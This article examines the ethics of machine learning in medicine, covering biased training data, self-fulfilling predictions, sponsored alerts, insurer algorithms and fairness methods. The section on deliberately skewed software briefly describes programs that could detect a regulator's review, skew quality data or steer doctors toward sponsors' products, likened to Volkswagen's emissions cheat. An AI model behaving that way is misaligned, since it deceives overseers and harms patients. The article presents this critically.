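# Nigam Shah on the ethical challenges of machine learning in health care

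## What did the 2018 article warn about, and how does a medical algorithm learn bias?

Nigam Shah is a researcher at Stanford University who trained in medicine and works on the computer analysis of patient records. In March 2018, Shah and two Stanford colleagues, Danton Char and David Magnus, published *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care* in the New England Journal of Medicine. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in past examples instead of following rules written out by a person. Companies were then rushing to build it into medical decisions, and the three wanted doctors to think about the ethics before the products arrived.

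Char, the first author, was an assistant professor of anesthesiology who also studied the ethics of genetic testing in critically ill children. Magnus, the senior author, directed Stanford's Center for Biomedical Ethics. Shah was an associate professor of medicine. Hannon (2018), in *Researchers say use of artificial intelligence in medicine raises ethical questions*, reported that Shah was himself helping to lead a pilot of an algorithm that predicted which patients needed a palliative care consultation.

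Their article is a three-page opinion piece with five references and no new data. It raises three concerns. Algorithms may pick up bias from the records that developers train them on. Companies or hospitals may skew them toward profit or flattering quality scores. And a program that stands between doctor and patient may make the doctor's duty to act in the patient's interest less clear. The authors gave a few examples of bias in medicine and cited a single study of patients, so most of their discussion of it was a forecast.

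### From past records to a decision

A risk model is a program that estimates from a patient's record the probability of an outcome such as death or a heart attack. To build one, developers collect the records of past patients and divide each into what doctors knew at the time (age, blood pressure, diagnoses) and what happened afterward, called the label. The program compares its estimates with the labels and adjusts the weight on each piece of information until the errors stop shrinking. Developers then test it on records they held back. Older models used a handful of variables, but *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) mentions a model for hospital readmissions that drew on hundreds of thousands of pieces of information, including the free text of doctors' notes.

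A predicted probability affects care only once someone sets a threshold, the risk at or above which doctors offer a patient an intervention. For example, a clinic might prescribe a cholesterol drug to everyone whose predicted risk of a heart attack is 10% or more. When a treatment is harsh or scarce, as ventilators were during the pandemic, doctors may instead reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) examines this practice in detail.

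Training only improves how closely an algorithm's estimates match the records. If the records contain little data about some people, or reflect the care people received more than the effects of their disease, the estimates can match the records closely and still be wrong for their intended use.

### Groups missing from the data

Char and colleagues gave genetics as one example. If researchers have done few or no genetic studies in a population, a program that predicts outcomes from genetic findings will be biased for that population. Magnus made a similar point to The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, about the lack of racial diversity in genome-wide association studies, which scan many people's DNA for variants linked to a disease. The bias arises because training minimizes total error across all patients. If only 50 of 10,000 patients come from one group, the weights that minimize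 total error are more or less the weights that suit the other 9,950.

Their other example was the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a largely white Massachusetts town since 1948 and produced a widely used formula for cardiovascular risk. Char and colleagues wrote that attempts to use its data in nonwhite populations had led to both overestimates and underestimates of risk, citing *Race/Ethnic Differences in the Associations of the Framingham Risk Factors* (Gijsberts, Groenewegen and colleagues, 2015).

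The cited study supports the claim only indirectly. Gijsberts and colleagues pooled 60,211 people from 15 cohorts, 46,788 of them White, and tested whether each Framingham risk factor was linked equally strongly to risk in every ethnic group. For heart attack and stroke, age and cholesterol were not. Ten more years of age multiplied the risk by 1.89 in White participants but by 1.52 in Black participants, while cholesterol was linked somewhat more strongly to risk in Black participants. These differences are a good reason to expect a formula fitted to White patients to be inaccurate for other groups, but the team did not compare anyone's Framingham score with what later happened to them. The remark about over- and underestimation is in their introduction, where they credit it to an earlier study in London.

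The real evidence comes from that London study, *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease* (Tillin, Hughes and colleagues, 2013), which compared predicted with observed risk over ten years in white Europeans, South Asians and African Caribbeans. Among South Asian women, the Framingham formula predicted less than half the observed risk (a ratio of 0.43). Among African Caribbeans, it overestimated risk but still missed most of the people who fell ill. At the usual threshold of 20%, it flagged 107 African Caribbeans, nine of whom had an event. Those nine were only 24% of the African Caribbeans who had one.

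So the claim in the 2018 article holds, though the numbers are small and Tillin and colleagues urge caution about them. Ethnicity cannot account for all of the error, since the formula also underpredicted risk for white European women (a ratio of 0.73). Adding ethnicity as an input did not help much. QRISK2, a newer British score that includes it, had a ratio of 0.52 for South Asian women and flagged only 10% of the African Caribbeans who had events.

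### Unequal care recorded as biology

Adding data from more patients in a neglected group will not fix a model if their records reflect that neglect. Char and colleagues pointed out that care already varies by race, and that subtler forms of discrimination are hard to anticipate and therefore hard to keep out of an algorithm. Nine months later, Rajkomar and colleagues called one version of this problem label bias, meaning that the recorded outcome does not mean the same thing for every patient. For example, if doctors used to send too few Black women with chest pain for cardiac catheterization, a procedure that looks for blocked arteries, a model that accurately reproduces those decisions will also recommend it for too few of them.

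In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published the best-known confirmation, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program did not use race as an input. Its label was each patient's medical costs in the coming year. These costs were a proxy outcome, meaning a recorded quantity used in place of the thing of interest, in this case illness.

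Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected everyone above the 97th percentile of risk for the extra help. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The program still did well at its stated task of predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed this gap to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to mistrust and discrimination in the clinic. An accurate forecast of cost therefore had to understate illness in Black patients.

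Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had worse diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia. These measurements provide a check on the count of diagnoses, which might mislead because people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses.

To estimate the effect on enrollment, the team simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could have closed some of that gap, since the hospital asked them to consider everyone above the 55th percentile, but they closed very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen randomly among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen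 those among them with the most predicted chronic conditions. These figures came from one hospital, but the manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and got the same result.

A developer can replace cost with a better measure, but large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also take in doctors' notes, where unequal treatment can persist in the tone. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. In the neutral version of one note, the patient "still has 10/10 pain"; in the stigmatizing version, the patient "is insisting" on it. Vital signs and test results were identical in both versions. All nine models tended to recommend less care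 after the stigmatizing notes. One such sentence was enough to shift the recommendations, and more sentences shifted them further. Having the models reason more before answering reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Having them first rewrite the note in neutral words worked less well.

In the same experiment, the patient's stated race, age and gender mattered far less than the wording, and a larger test is consistent with this. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on pain cases, varying only the patient's race and sex, which were stated outright or implied by a name. None of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after statistical correction, whereas an earlier study using cases from the same collection found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender. The result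 is firmer for pain ratings than for opioid decisions, where one part of the work, on four models, could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

Both teams used written cases rather than live patients. Still, the crude response to a racial label seems to have faded, while the response to a clinician's contempt seems to persist. If clinicians write "claims" and "insists" more often about one group than another, even a model that ignores race will pass on the difference.

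### Predictions that make themselves true

When doctors act on a model's output, they change the records that developers will use to train the next version. Char and colleagues imagined clinicians who always withdraw care from extremely premature babies or from patients with a certain brain injury. A program trained on those cases may classify these conditions as always fatal.

In an interview with The Stanford Daily, Shah said that if a certain kind of patient with disease X never gets treatment, "the algorithm will conclude that if you have disease X, you always die." A doctor who then uses that prediction to decide who is worth treating will continue to leave these patients untreated.

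Suppose 100 patients have a condition that is always fatal without treatment, and treatment would save 40 of them. Doctors think the outlook is poor and treat only 10, who are representative of the group. Four of those survive. The records now show 96 deaths, so a model trained on them predicts a 96% risk of death. That figure is accurate for past patients as a whole, but only 60% of treated patients die. If doctors consider a 96% risk hopeless and stop treating anyone, the next 100 patients all die, and the new records show a 100% death rate. When doctors treat n of the 100 patients, 100 − 0.4n die, so the model's figure depends on how many patients doctors treat as well as on the disease.

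A hospital that audited this model would find little wrong, since it predicted 96 deaths and 100 occurred. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved more generally that a model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling. They call a model harmful if some group of patients fares worse after doctors start using it, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC then holds steady or rises. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who does not.) In their hypothetical example, a cancer center gives palliative radiotherapy only to the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment, even though their tumors respond better to radiation. They then die even sooner, which makes them easier to distinguish from the other patients and raises the AUROC.

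Judging a model by accuracy alone is just as much of a problem in the opposite case, when doctors treat high-risk patients and the treatment works. The predicted heart attacks then do not happen, and the AUROC falls.

The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that used to treat either everybody or nobody. Like the 2018 article, it argues from constructed cases, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how often it occurs. The conditions for it do exist in practice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

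Recording who received treatment partly fixes the problem. In the example, 6 of the 10 treated patients died and all 90 of the others did, so a model with that extra field can report a 60% risk with treatment and 100% without. An estimate from ten patients is unreliable, and if doctors had picked the ten strongest, the 60% would also make the treatment look more effective than it is. Analysts would then have to adjust for whatever guided the choice, but they would have data to work with. After a year in which nobody receives treatment, the field holds the same value for every patient, and no statistical method can determine from 100 untreated deaths what treatment would have done. Doctors would need evidence from elsewhere, such as older records, a hospital that still treats such patients, or a clinical trial.

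### Whether algorithms could narrow the gaps

Char and colleagues also said that machine learning might help resolve disparities if developers compensated for known biases or used the programs to find where research was missing. Rajkomar and colleagues went further and argued that hospitals should build models to advance equity as well as guard against harm.

The strongest support comes from the study of the cost algorithm, in which Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients and changed only the label. When the label was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. Their share was 21.0% when the label was avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to replace cost with an index that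 combined cost and health. Under the original label, Black patients in the national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, a far larger reduction than doctors at the hospital had achieved through their own discretion.

Developers can also look for a bad label before they build an algorithm. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a tool that compares candidate outcomes on a small sample. In a test modeled on the cost algorithm, AEquity's developers used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, to identify the outcome least distorted by race.

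These results come from scores computed from old records. The 84% refers to how patients would be ranked, and Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure whether any patient became healthier. The remedy also works only if a better label is available. The files of patients whom the cost algorithm had passed over already contained diagnoses and blood tests, but if doctors have stopped treating a group, its files have no such data to use instead.

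## Whose interests does a medical algorithm serve, and what happens to the doctor's duty?

The biases described so far are mostly accidents. The cost algorithm passed over Black patients without anyone needing to wish them harm. Char and colleagues also worried about deliberately skewed software, and they gave two examples from outside medicine. Uber built a tool called Greyball to predict which people hailing a ride might be undercover law-enforcement officers, which helped the company get around local regulations. Volkswagen wrote software that cut its cars' nitrogen oxide emissions during emissions tests so that they would pass.

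Companies that build clinical software could face similar temptations. Public ratings and payment rates increasingly depend on quality indicators, so a developer might train a program to steer doctors toward whatever raises the score, whether or not that improves care. If a hospital's rating depends on how many surgical patients die, for example, a program could improve the rating by advising against surgery for the sickest. A program might also skew the data a hospital submits for public evaluation, or detect when a regulator is reviewing it. It might recommend drugs, tests or devices in which its designer or purchaser has a stake, or change where doctors refer patients, without the doctors knowing.

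Uber and Volkswagen both wanted to fool inspectors, so the analogies fit software that misleads reviewers. They fit less well with software that steers doctors toward profitable orders, because in that case the company has to fool the doctor.

Magnus told The Stanford Daily that he was "most worried about" intentional bias, and that even not-for-profit hospitals face pressure over costs. His example was an algorithm that allocates intensive care beds according to patients' insurance status. Such a program could work as intended, with no errors in its data, and a hospital using it would still betray the patients it turned away.

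The same prediction can also serve opposite goals. In *Ethical questions journalists should consider when reporting on AI in health care*, Char told Vesely about algorithms that predict at admission which patients will die within 30 days. Patients in their last month of life are very expensive to treat, so a hospital could use the forecast to limit spending on them, or to offer them better-targeted care. Stanford intended its palliative care pilot for the second, benign purpose, and Magnus told Hannon that doctors and designers were working closely together on it.

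### A drug company pays for an alert

The warning about profit described something that was already happening. In January 2020 the Department of Justice announced in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* that Practice Fusion, a San Francisco maker of electronic health record software, had admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid maker. The company had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and had promoted the deal as a good return on investment because of the added prescriptions. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and had input into its design.

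Those facts come from the criminal case, in which the company agreed to pay more than $26 million in fines and forfeiture. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims that no court has ruled on. The government alleged that Practice Fusion made thirteen other deals for alerts meant to increase sales of drug companies' products. It also alleged that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for when an alert appeared, and in some cases drafted the wording. The department said that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but did not estimate how many they would have written anyway.

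Another civil allegation more closely resembles the Volkswagen case. To get its software certified, Practice Fusion allegedly told the certifying body that users could export standard summaries for all their patients, although several versions could not. After certification, the company allegedly disabled the feature.

People chose the criteria for the alerts, so none of this required machine learning. With a risk model, a sponsor could get the same effect by influencing the choice of label or lowering the threshold, and a doctor would find that harder to spot than a badly chosen guideline. The agreement with prosecutors still allows sponsored alerts, but an independent organization must now approve each one before Practice Fusion can use it.

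### The lawsuits over nH Predict

An insurer's algorithm can affect care without the doctor ever seeing it. In *Machine learning in medicine*, Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen (2018) warned that insurers might refuse to cover a treatment when a program recommends against it. Two pending lawsuits over a tool called nH Predict allege something similar in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare coverage.

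The tool comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought for about $2.5 billion. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The lead plaintiff in the case against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

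The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors to decide when coverage should end, which the company denies. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told the trade outlet Becker's that the tool is "a guide" to what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

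The 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit and, as Potter notes, is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if an insurer denied 10,000 patients, 20 would appeal and 18 would win, and there would be no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. High reversal rates are also normal in this market. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, and patients who appealed won more than 80% of the time. The 90% figure is a good reason to distrust denials, but it does not measure how often the algorithm is wrong.

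A more telling allegation is that naviHealth expected employees to follow the estimate closely, whether or not it called the tool a guide. Citing the news site STAT, Potter writes that the company's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

No court has yet decided whether the plaintiffs' account is true. In February 2025 the Minnesota judge dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents the plaintiffs had requested in six of seven categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. That August, UnitedHealth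 Group called the central allegation false in *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) and noted that neither side had yet questioned any witnesses under oath. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members. A trial could begin around December 2027.

The other case is against Humana in Kentucky. In August 2025, a judge allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The US District Court's *Order* (2026) records that the plaintiffs have since asked for more time before they seek to represent a class.

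### From one doctor to a health care system

A doctor has a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's interest. Kickbacks and coverage denials put outside pressure on that duty, but Char and colleagues thought machine learning could weaken it even if everyone involved meant well.

Char and colleagues began their argument with how hospitals organize work. Doctors increasingly work in shifts, so fewer of them follow an illness from first symptoms to final outcome. A doctor who sees only part of each case learns less from experience and relies more on published studies and the data in hospital systems. Char and colleagues called this pooled knowledge the "collective medical mind". They saw an opportunity in it and cited a 2014 proposal, which Shah co-wrote, for a "green button" that would let doctors consult aggregate patient data while treating someone.

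But pooled data may acquire an authority that nobody intended. Experts often disagree about the right diagnosis or the best treatment, and building one side's answer into a program can make that answer look more settled than the evidence allows. If doctors turn to the program for diagnoses and advice, and not just for support, it becomes an actor in the patient's care. Char and colleagues concluded that such tools must be bound by the same principles as clinicians, including beneficence (doing good for the patient) and respect for patients.

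Medicine has traditionally rested on a promise between one doctor and one patient. The three wrote that as the patient's main relationship shifts to a health care system, "notions of personal responsibility have been lost", and a learning program makes it even less clear who is party to the promise.

The argument is convincing about the problem but offers little in the way of a solution. A program cannot be loyal, be sued or lose a medical license, so holding it to a doctor's ethical standards has to mean holding some person or company to them, and the article does not say which. Char put much the same question to Vesely, asking who is responsible when a decision based on machine learning turns out badly, and left it open.

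Confidentiality is the most concrete part of the argument. Char and colleagues pointed out that with electronic records, a doctor who wants to keep something truly confidential has to leave it out of the record. Suppose a patient mentions a past opioid addiction and asks the doctor not to write it down. If the doctor agrees, a program that warns of risky prescriptions will have no basis for a warning about this patient. If the doctor writes it down, everyone with access to the record can see it. The article overstates the harm when it says that patients whose data are not recorded "can't benefit", because a program can still use the rest of the record. But the patient does have to give up some privacy for some accuracy, and doctors had less reason to press for that when only people read the records.

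Since then, this pressure has come less from risk models than from note-taking software. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, said that AI scribes are now widespread in better-funded organizations, speaking on a podcast introduced in *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy* (Duff-Brown, 2026). A scribe listens to the whole visit, produces a full transcript and summarizes it for the doctor. Doctors used to be able to leave something out of the record by not typing it, but with a scribe, someone has to switch off the recording or delete the passage. Mello thought some patients might become more hesitant about what they say. Risk predictors and tools that help doctors make decisions are much less common than scribes, so the article's picture of software as an actor in care is still largely a forecast.

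### An algorithm as a laboratory test

Shah was more relaxed when speaking for himself to The Stanford Daily than in the article he co-wrote. He warned against "blind faith" in algorithms but wanted doctors to start using them, so that people could learn to design them properly. He said that doctors and patients still make the decisions, and that an algorithm's output is "like the result of a laboratory test", which a doctor interprets alongside everything else about the case.

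The two views are partly compatible. Shah described how doctors should use an algorithm, and the article describes what may happen if they stop using it that way. A doctor who sees a high potassium reading asks whether the sample was damaged and what drugs the patient takes before deciding what to do. A doctor can question a predicted 12% risk of a heart attack in much the same way.

The comparison works less well when an algorithm makes a recommendation, because a potassium reading does not come with a suggested drug. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that laboratory instruments supply data for the doctor to interpret, whereas AI systems supply interpretations.

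A doctor's judgment is not a sufficient safeguard when the doctor cannot see who shaped the recommendation. Suppose a doctor is treating a patient with chronic pain, and an alert like Practice Fusion's suggests an extended-release opioid. The doctor knows the patient's history, examines the patient and weighs the advice carefully, as Shah asked. But the most important fact is that the opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert, and the doctor cannot learn this from anything about the patient. The doctor might still reject the alert on medical grounds. If the doctor accepts it, the patient gets advice shaped by a company with no loyalty to the patient, even though the doctor giving it is loyal.

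So Shah's comparison holds only if the doctor knows what the result measures, how it tends to go wrong, and whether whoever produced it gains from what the doctor does next. Laboratories usually meet this condition, but software vendors may not. The duty can stay with the doctor when the condition is met, but if a vendor or hospital hides what it stands to gain, the doctor cannot carry the duty alone, and the article's position that builders and buyers must share it makes more sense.

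### Whether doctors keep their own judgment

To interpret a result in context, a doctor must also be willing and able to disagree with it. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had made up the suggestions and made 12 of 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy would drop in ordinary practice.

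Char and colleagues hoped that doctors would protect themselves by learning how the programs work. A small randomized trial gives some reason to doubt this. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, yet those given advice with serious errors planted in it reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Doctors can also err by ignoring good advice. In another trial in the review, doctors with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored only slightly higher on diagnosis than doctors without it (76% against 74%), although the model scored 92% by itself.

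A slower danger is that doctors lose skills they no longer practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). In late 2021 the clinics began using a system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, switching it on for some days and off for others. The team compared the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

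The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. The patients in the two periods also differed. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, notes in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the team did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any loss may have been limited to less dangerous growths.

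A more careful study has since found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of a similar system. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps in more examinations while using the system (39.5%, up from 31.9%), but after it was removed, their adjusted detection rate was no higher or lower than at the start.

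The two results may both be right. The Norwegian team did not count polyps under 5 millimeters, so it could have missed a decline in finding small adenomas. Its doctors also stopped using AI completely, while the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it. For now, the evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills is weak, and the evidence that wrong advice misleads them in the moment is somewhat stronger. Neither is a reason to refuse AI's help. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without, and a doctor who owes patients the best available care has to consider that benefit too.

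### Telling patients

Patients may want to know when software is involved in their care. Vayena and colleagues argued in 2018 that the level of risk might determine whether and how to inform patients about fully automated decisions. They added that doctors cannot explain a tool to patients until its developers have explained its general logic to the doctors.

Patients often ask more practical questions. The patients Mello interviewed about scribes and similar tools wanted to know where the information from the conversation goes, who keeps it and how it is used, she said in the podcast that Duff-Brown introduced. They also saw the value of saving doctors' time. Their questions concern confidentiality and other people's interests, and a notice saying only that the clinic uses AI would not answer them.

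The insurance cases have also made disclosure a legal question. The surviving claims against Humana rest partly on the allegation that it did not tell members it was using AI software to make coverage decisions. In the UnitedHealth case, the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) repeats the claim that members would not have paid what they did if they had known nH Predict would replace the review they were promised.

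Doctors, however, can disclose only what they know. A doctor who used Practice Fusion's software could have told every patient about its alerts without knowing to mention the opioid maker's money. The company's agreement with prosecutors required it to publish documents about its conduct on a website, but by then doctors had been writing prescriptions after sponsored alerts for about five years.

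## Does forcing equal error rates make a risk model fairer?

A risk model may work worse for some patients than for others, even when a doctor knows who built it and who paid for it. Between 2018 and 2022, Shah's group at Stanford wrote three papers on whether developers can reduce this unfairness through training, all with Stephen Pfohl as first author and Shah as last. In the first paper, they tried to make a model's error rates equal across groups of patients. By the third, they advised developers to estimate risk accurately for every group and let the error rates differ.

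### Statins and the 7.5% threshold

Two of the papers concern statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. US doctors decide whom to offer a statin partly from the patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. For more than a decade, guidelines recommended calculating this risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations and used a threshold of 7.5%. Researchers had fitted the equations to five American cohorts of Black and White patients, most of them White. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* (Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which the equations overestimated risk for Chinese patients and underestimated it for Korean women. Overestimating risk can expose a patient to side effects for little gain, and underestimating it can lead to a heart attack that a statin would have prevented.

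The 2026 guideline replaced the old equations with a newer set called PREVENT, as Khan and Eaton explain for the American Heart Association in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. It recommends a statin at a ten-year risk of 5% or more and calls one reasonable from 3%, after a discussion with the patient. It also allows one for some people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is low but whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a separate panel, used a higher threshold in *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022), recommending a statin for people with a risk of at least 10% and at least one risk factor, such as smoking or diabetes. Pfohl's papers predate PREVENT and use a threshold of 7.5%.

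### What each criterion requires

Most formal definitions of fairness start from two rates. The true positive rate is the share of patients the model places above the threshold among those who will have the outcome, and the false positive rate is the same share among those who will not. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same in every group. Equal opportunity is weaker, requiring only equal true positive rates, so that people who will have a heart attack are equally likely to be offered a statin whatever their group. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, whatever the outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, that means treating the same share of each group.

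A risk model is calibrated when its predictions match observed risk, so that one in ten patients given a 10% risk has the outcome. A model can be calibrated for a whole population while overestimating risk in one group and underestimating it in another, so the useful requirement is calibration within each group.

These criteria conflict when a disease is more common in one group. That group usually has more patients above any given threshold, so its true and false positive rates tend to be higher even if every risk estimate is correct.

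### Two networks trained against each other

Pfohl and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in September 2018, six months after the article by Char, Shah and Magnus. They cited that article as a sign of interest in the ethics of medical algorithms, and noted that few people had checked whether models built from patient records met any formal fairness criterion. They wanted a heart-disease model that satisfied equalized odds at every threshold.

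The method used two neural networks. One estimated a patient's risk from the record. The other predicted the patient's group from that estimate and from whether the patient later had a heart attack or stroke. Training alternated between the two. One step adjusted the second network to predict the group more accurately. The next adjusted the risk model to minimize its own error minus λ times the second network's error, where λ sets how much the second network counts. If the risk estimate ends up giving the second network no help in telling groups apart, either among patients who had either event or among those who had neither, then the estimates have the same distribution across groups within each of those two sets of patients. This condition is called equalized odds.

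The data came from 250,509 Stanford patients aged 40 or over, of whom 3,388 had an event during an average follow-up of just under three years. The team trained one ordinary model and three adversarial ones, one each for race, gender and age. AUROC fell from 0.773 for the ordinary model to 0.742 for the race model, 0.743 for the gender model and 0.694 for the age model. Part of the loss arose because the team picked, from the models with an AUROC above 0.7 on the validation data, the one whose predictions were most alike across groups.

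Error rates became more equal in some cases but not all. Across racial groups, variation in the false negative rate (the share of future cases a model misses) fell from 0.267 to 0.044, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Variation in the false positive rate rose from 0.451 to 0.563. The authors wrote that variation in both rates was greatly reduced, which is true for gender and age but not for race.

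Much of the difficulty in equalizing error rates by race came from 30,300 patients with no recorded race. Only 0.5% of them had an event, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% in the other groups. Training mostly moved their scores toward those of the other five groups, but it also disrupted those groups' scores, which had been fairly well aligned. AUROC for Black patients dropped from 0.785 to 0.740. The authors warned that if the data are too poor to predict well for one group, equalized odds limits every group to that level of performance.

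### The same test in 25 settings

One dataset and one training method are not much to go on. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, therefore ran a far larger comparison with a simpler method. They trained models to minimize

loss + λR,

where the loss is the ordinary prediction error and R measures how far the predictions depart from a chosen fairness criterion. With λ at zero this is ordinary training. They tried ten values of λ, from 0.001 to 10, with penalties for equalized odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity. They repeated this in 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, using Stanford hospital records, insurance claims and intensive care records. The outcomes included death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days.

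The penalties worsened performance within groups almost everywhere. For equalized odds and equal opportunity, heavier penalties made the model less accurate for every group, with few exceptions. Sometimes a penalty also failed to reduce the violation it targeted. When the team penalized unequal opportunity between men and women in predicting readmission, the violation was larger with the strongest penalty (0.0069) than with no penalty (0.0056).

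In the clearest exception, also for readmission at Stanford, a penalty for violating demographic parity raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. The ordinary model had ranked Black patients less accurately than Asian patients (0.78) or White patients (0.71), so there was room to improve. But Pfohl's first paper had called demographic parity of limited use in medicine, because it can stop a model from using real differences in risk. Such a penalty is worth testing, but one gain among so many comparisons is little reason to expect it to work.

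The three also objected more broadly to algorithmic fairness as a framework. Its criteria compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they ignore how housing, work, racism or access to care produced those outcomes, and what doctors do with a prediction. It treats race, sex and age as interchangeable labels, although a difference between the sexes may partly reflect physiology, while racial categories are social. It also considers one label at a time, which can hide harm to groups such as older Black women. The three concluded that forcing a model to meet a group criterion may "actively work against" health equity. They wanted developers to involve patients and community groups in the design, and to accept that the right decision may be not to use an algorithm.

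### Counting benefit and harm

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, but patients gain only if someone makes a better decision about their treatment. The third paper therefore turned to net benefit, which counts correct and unnecessary treatments at the threshold doctors use:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

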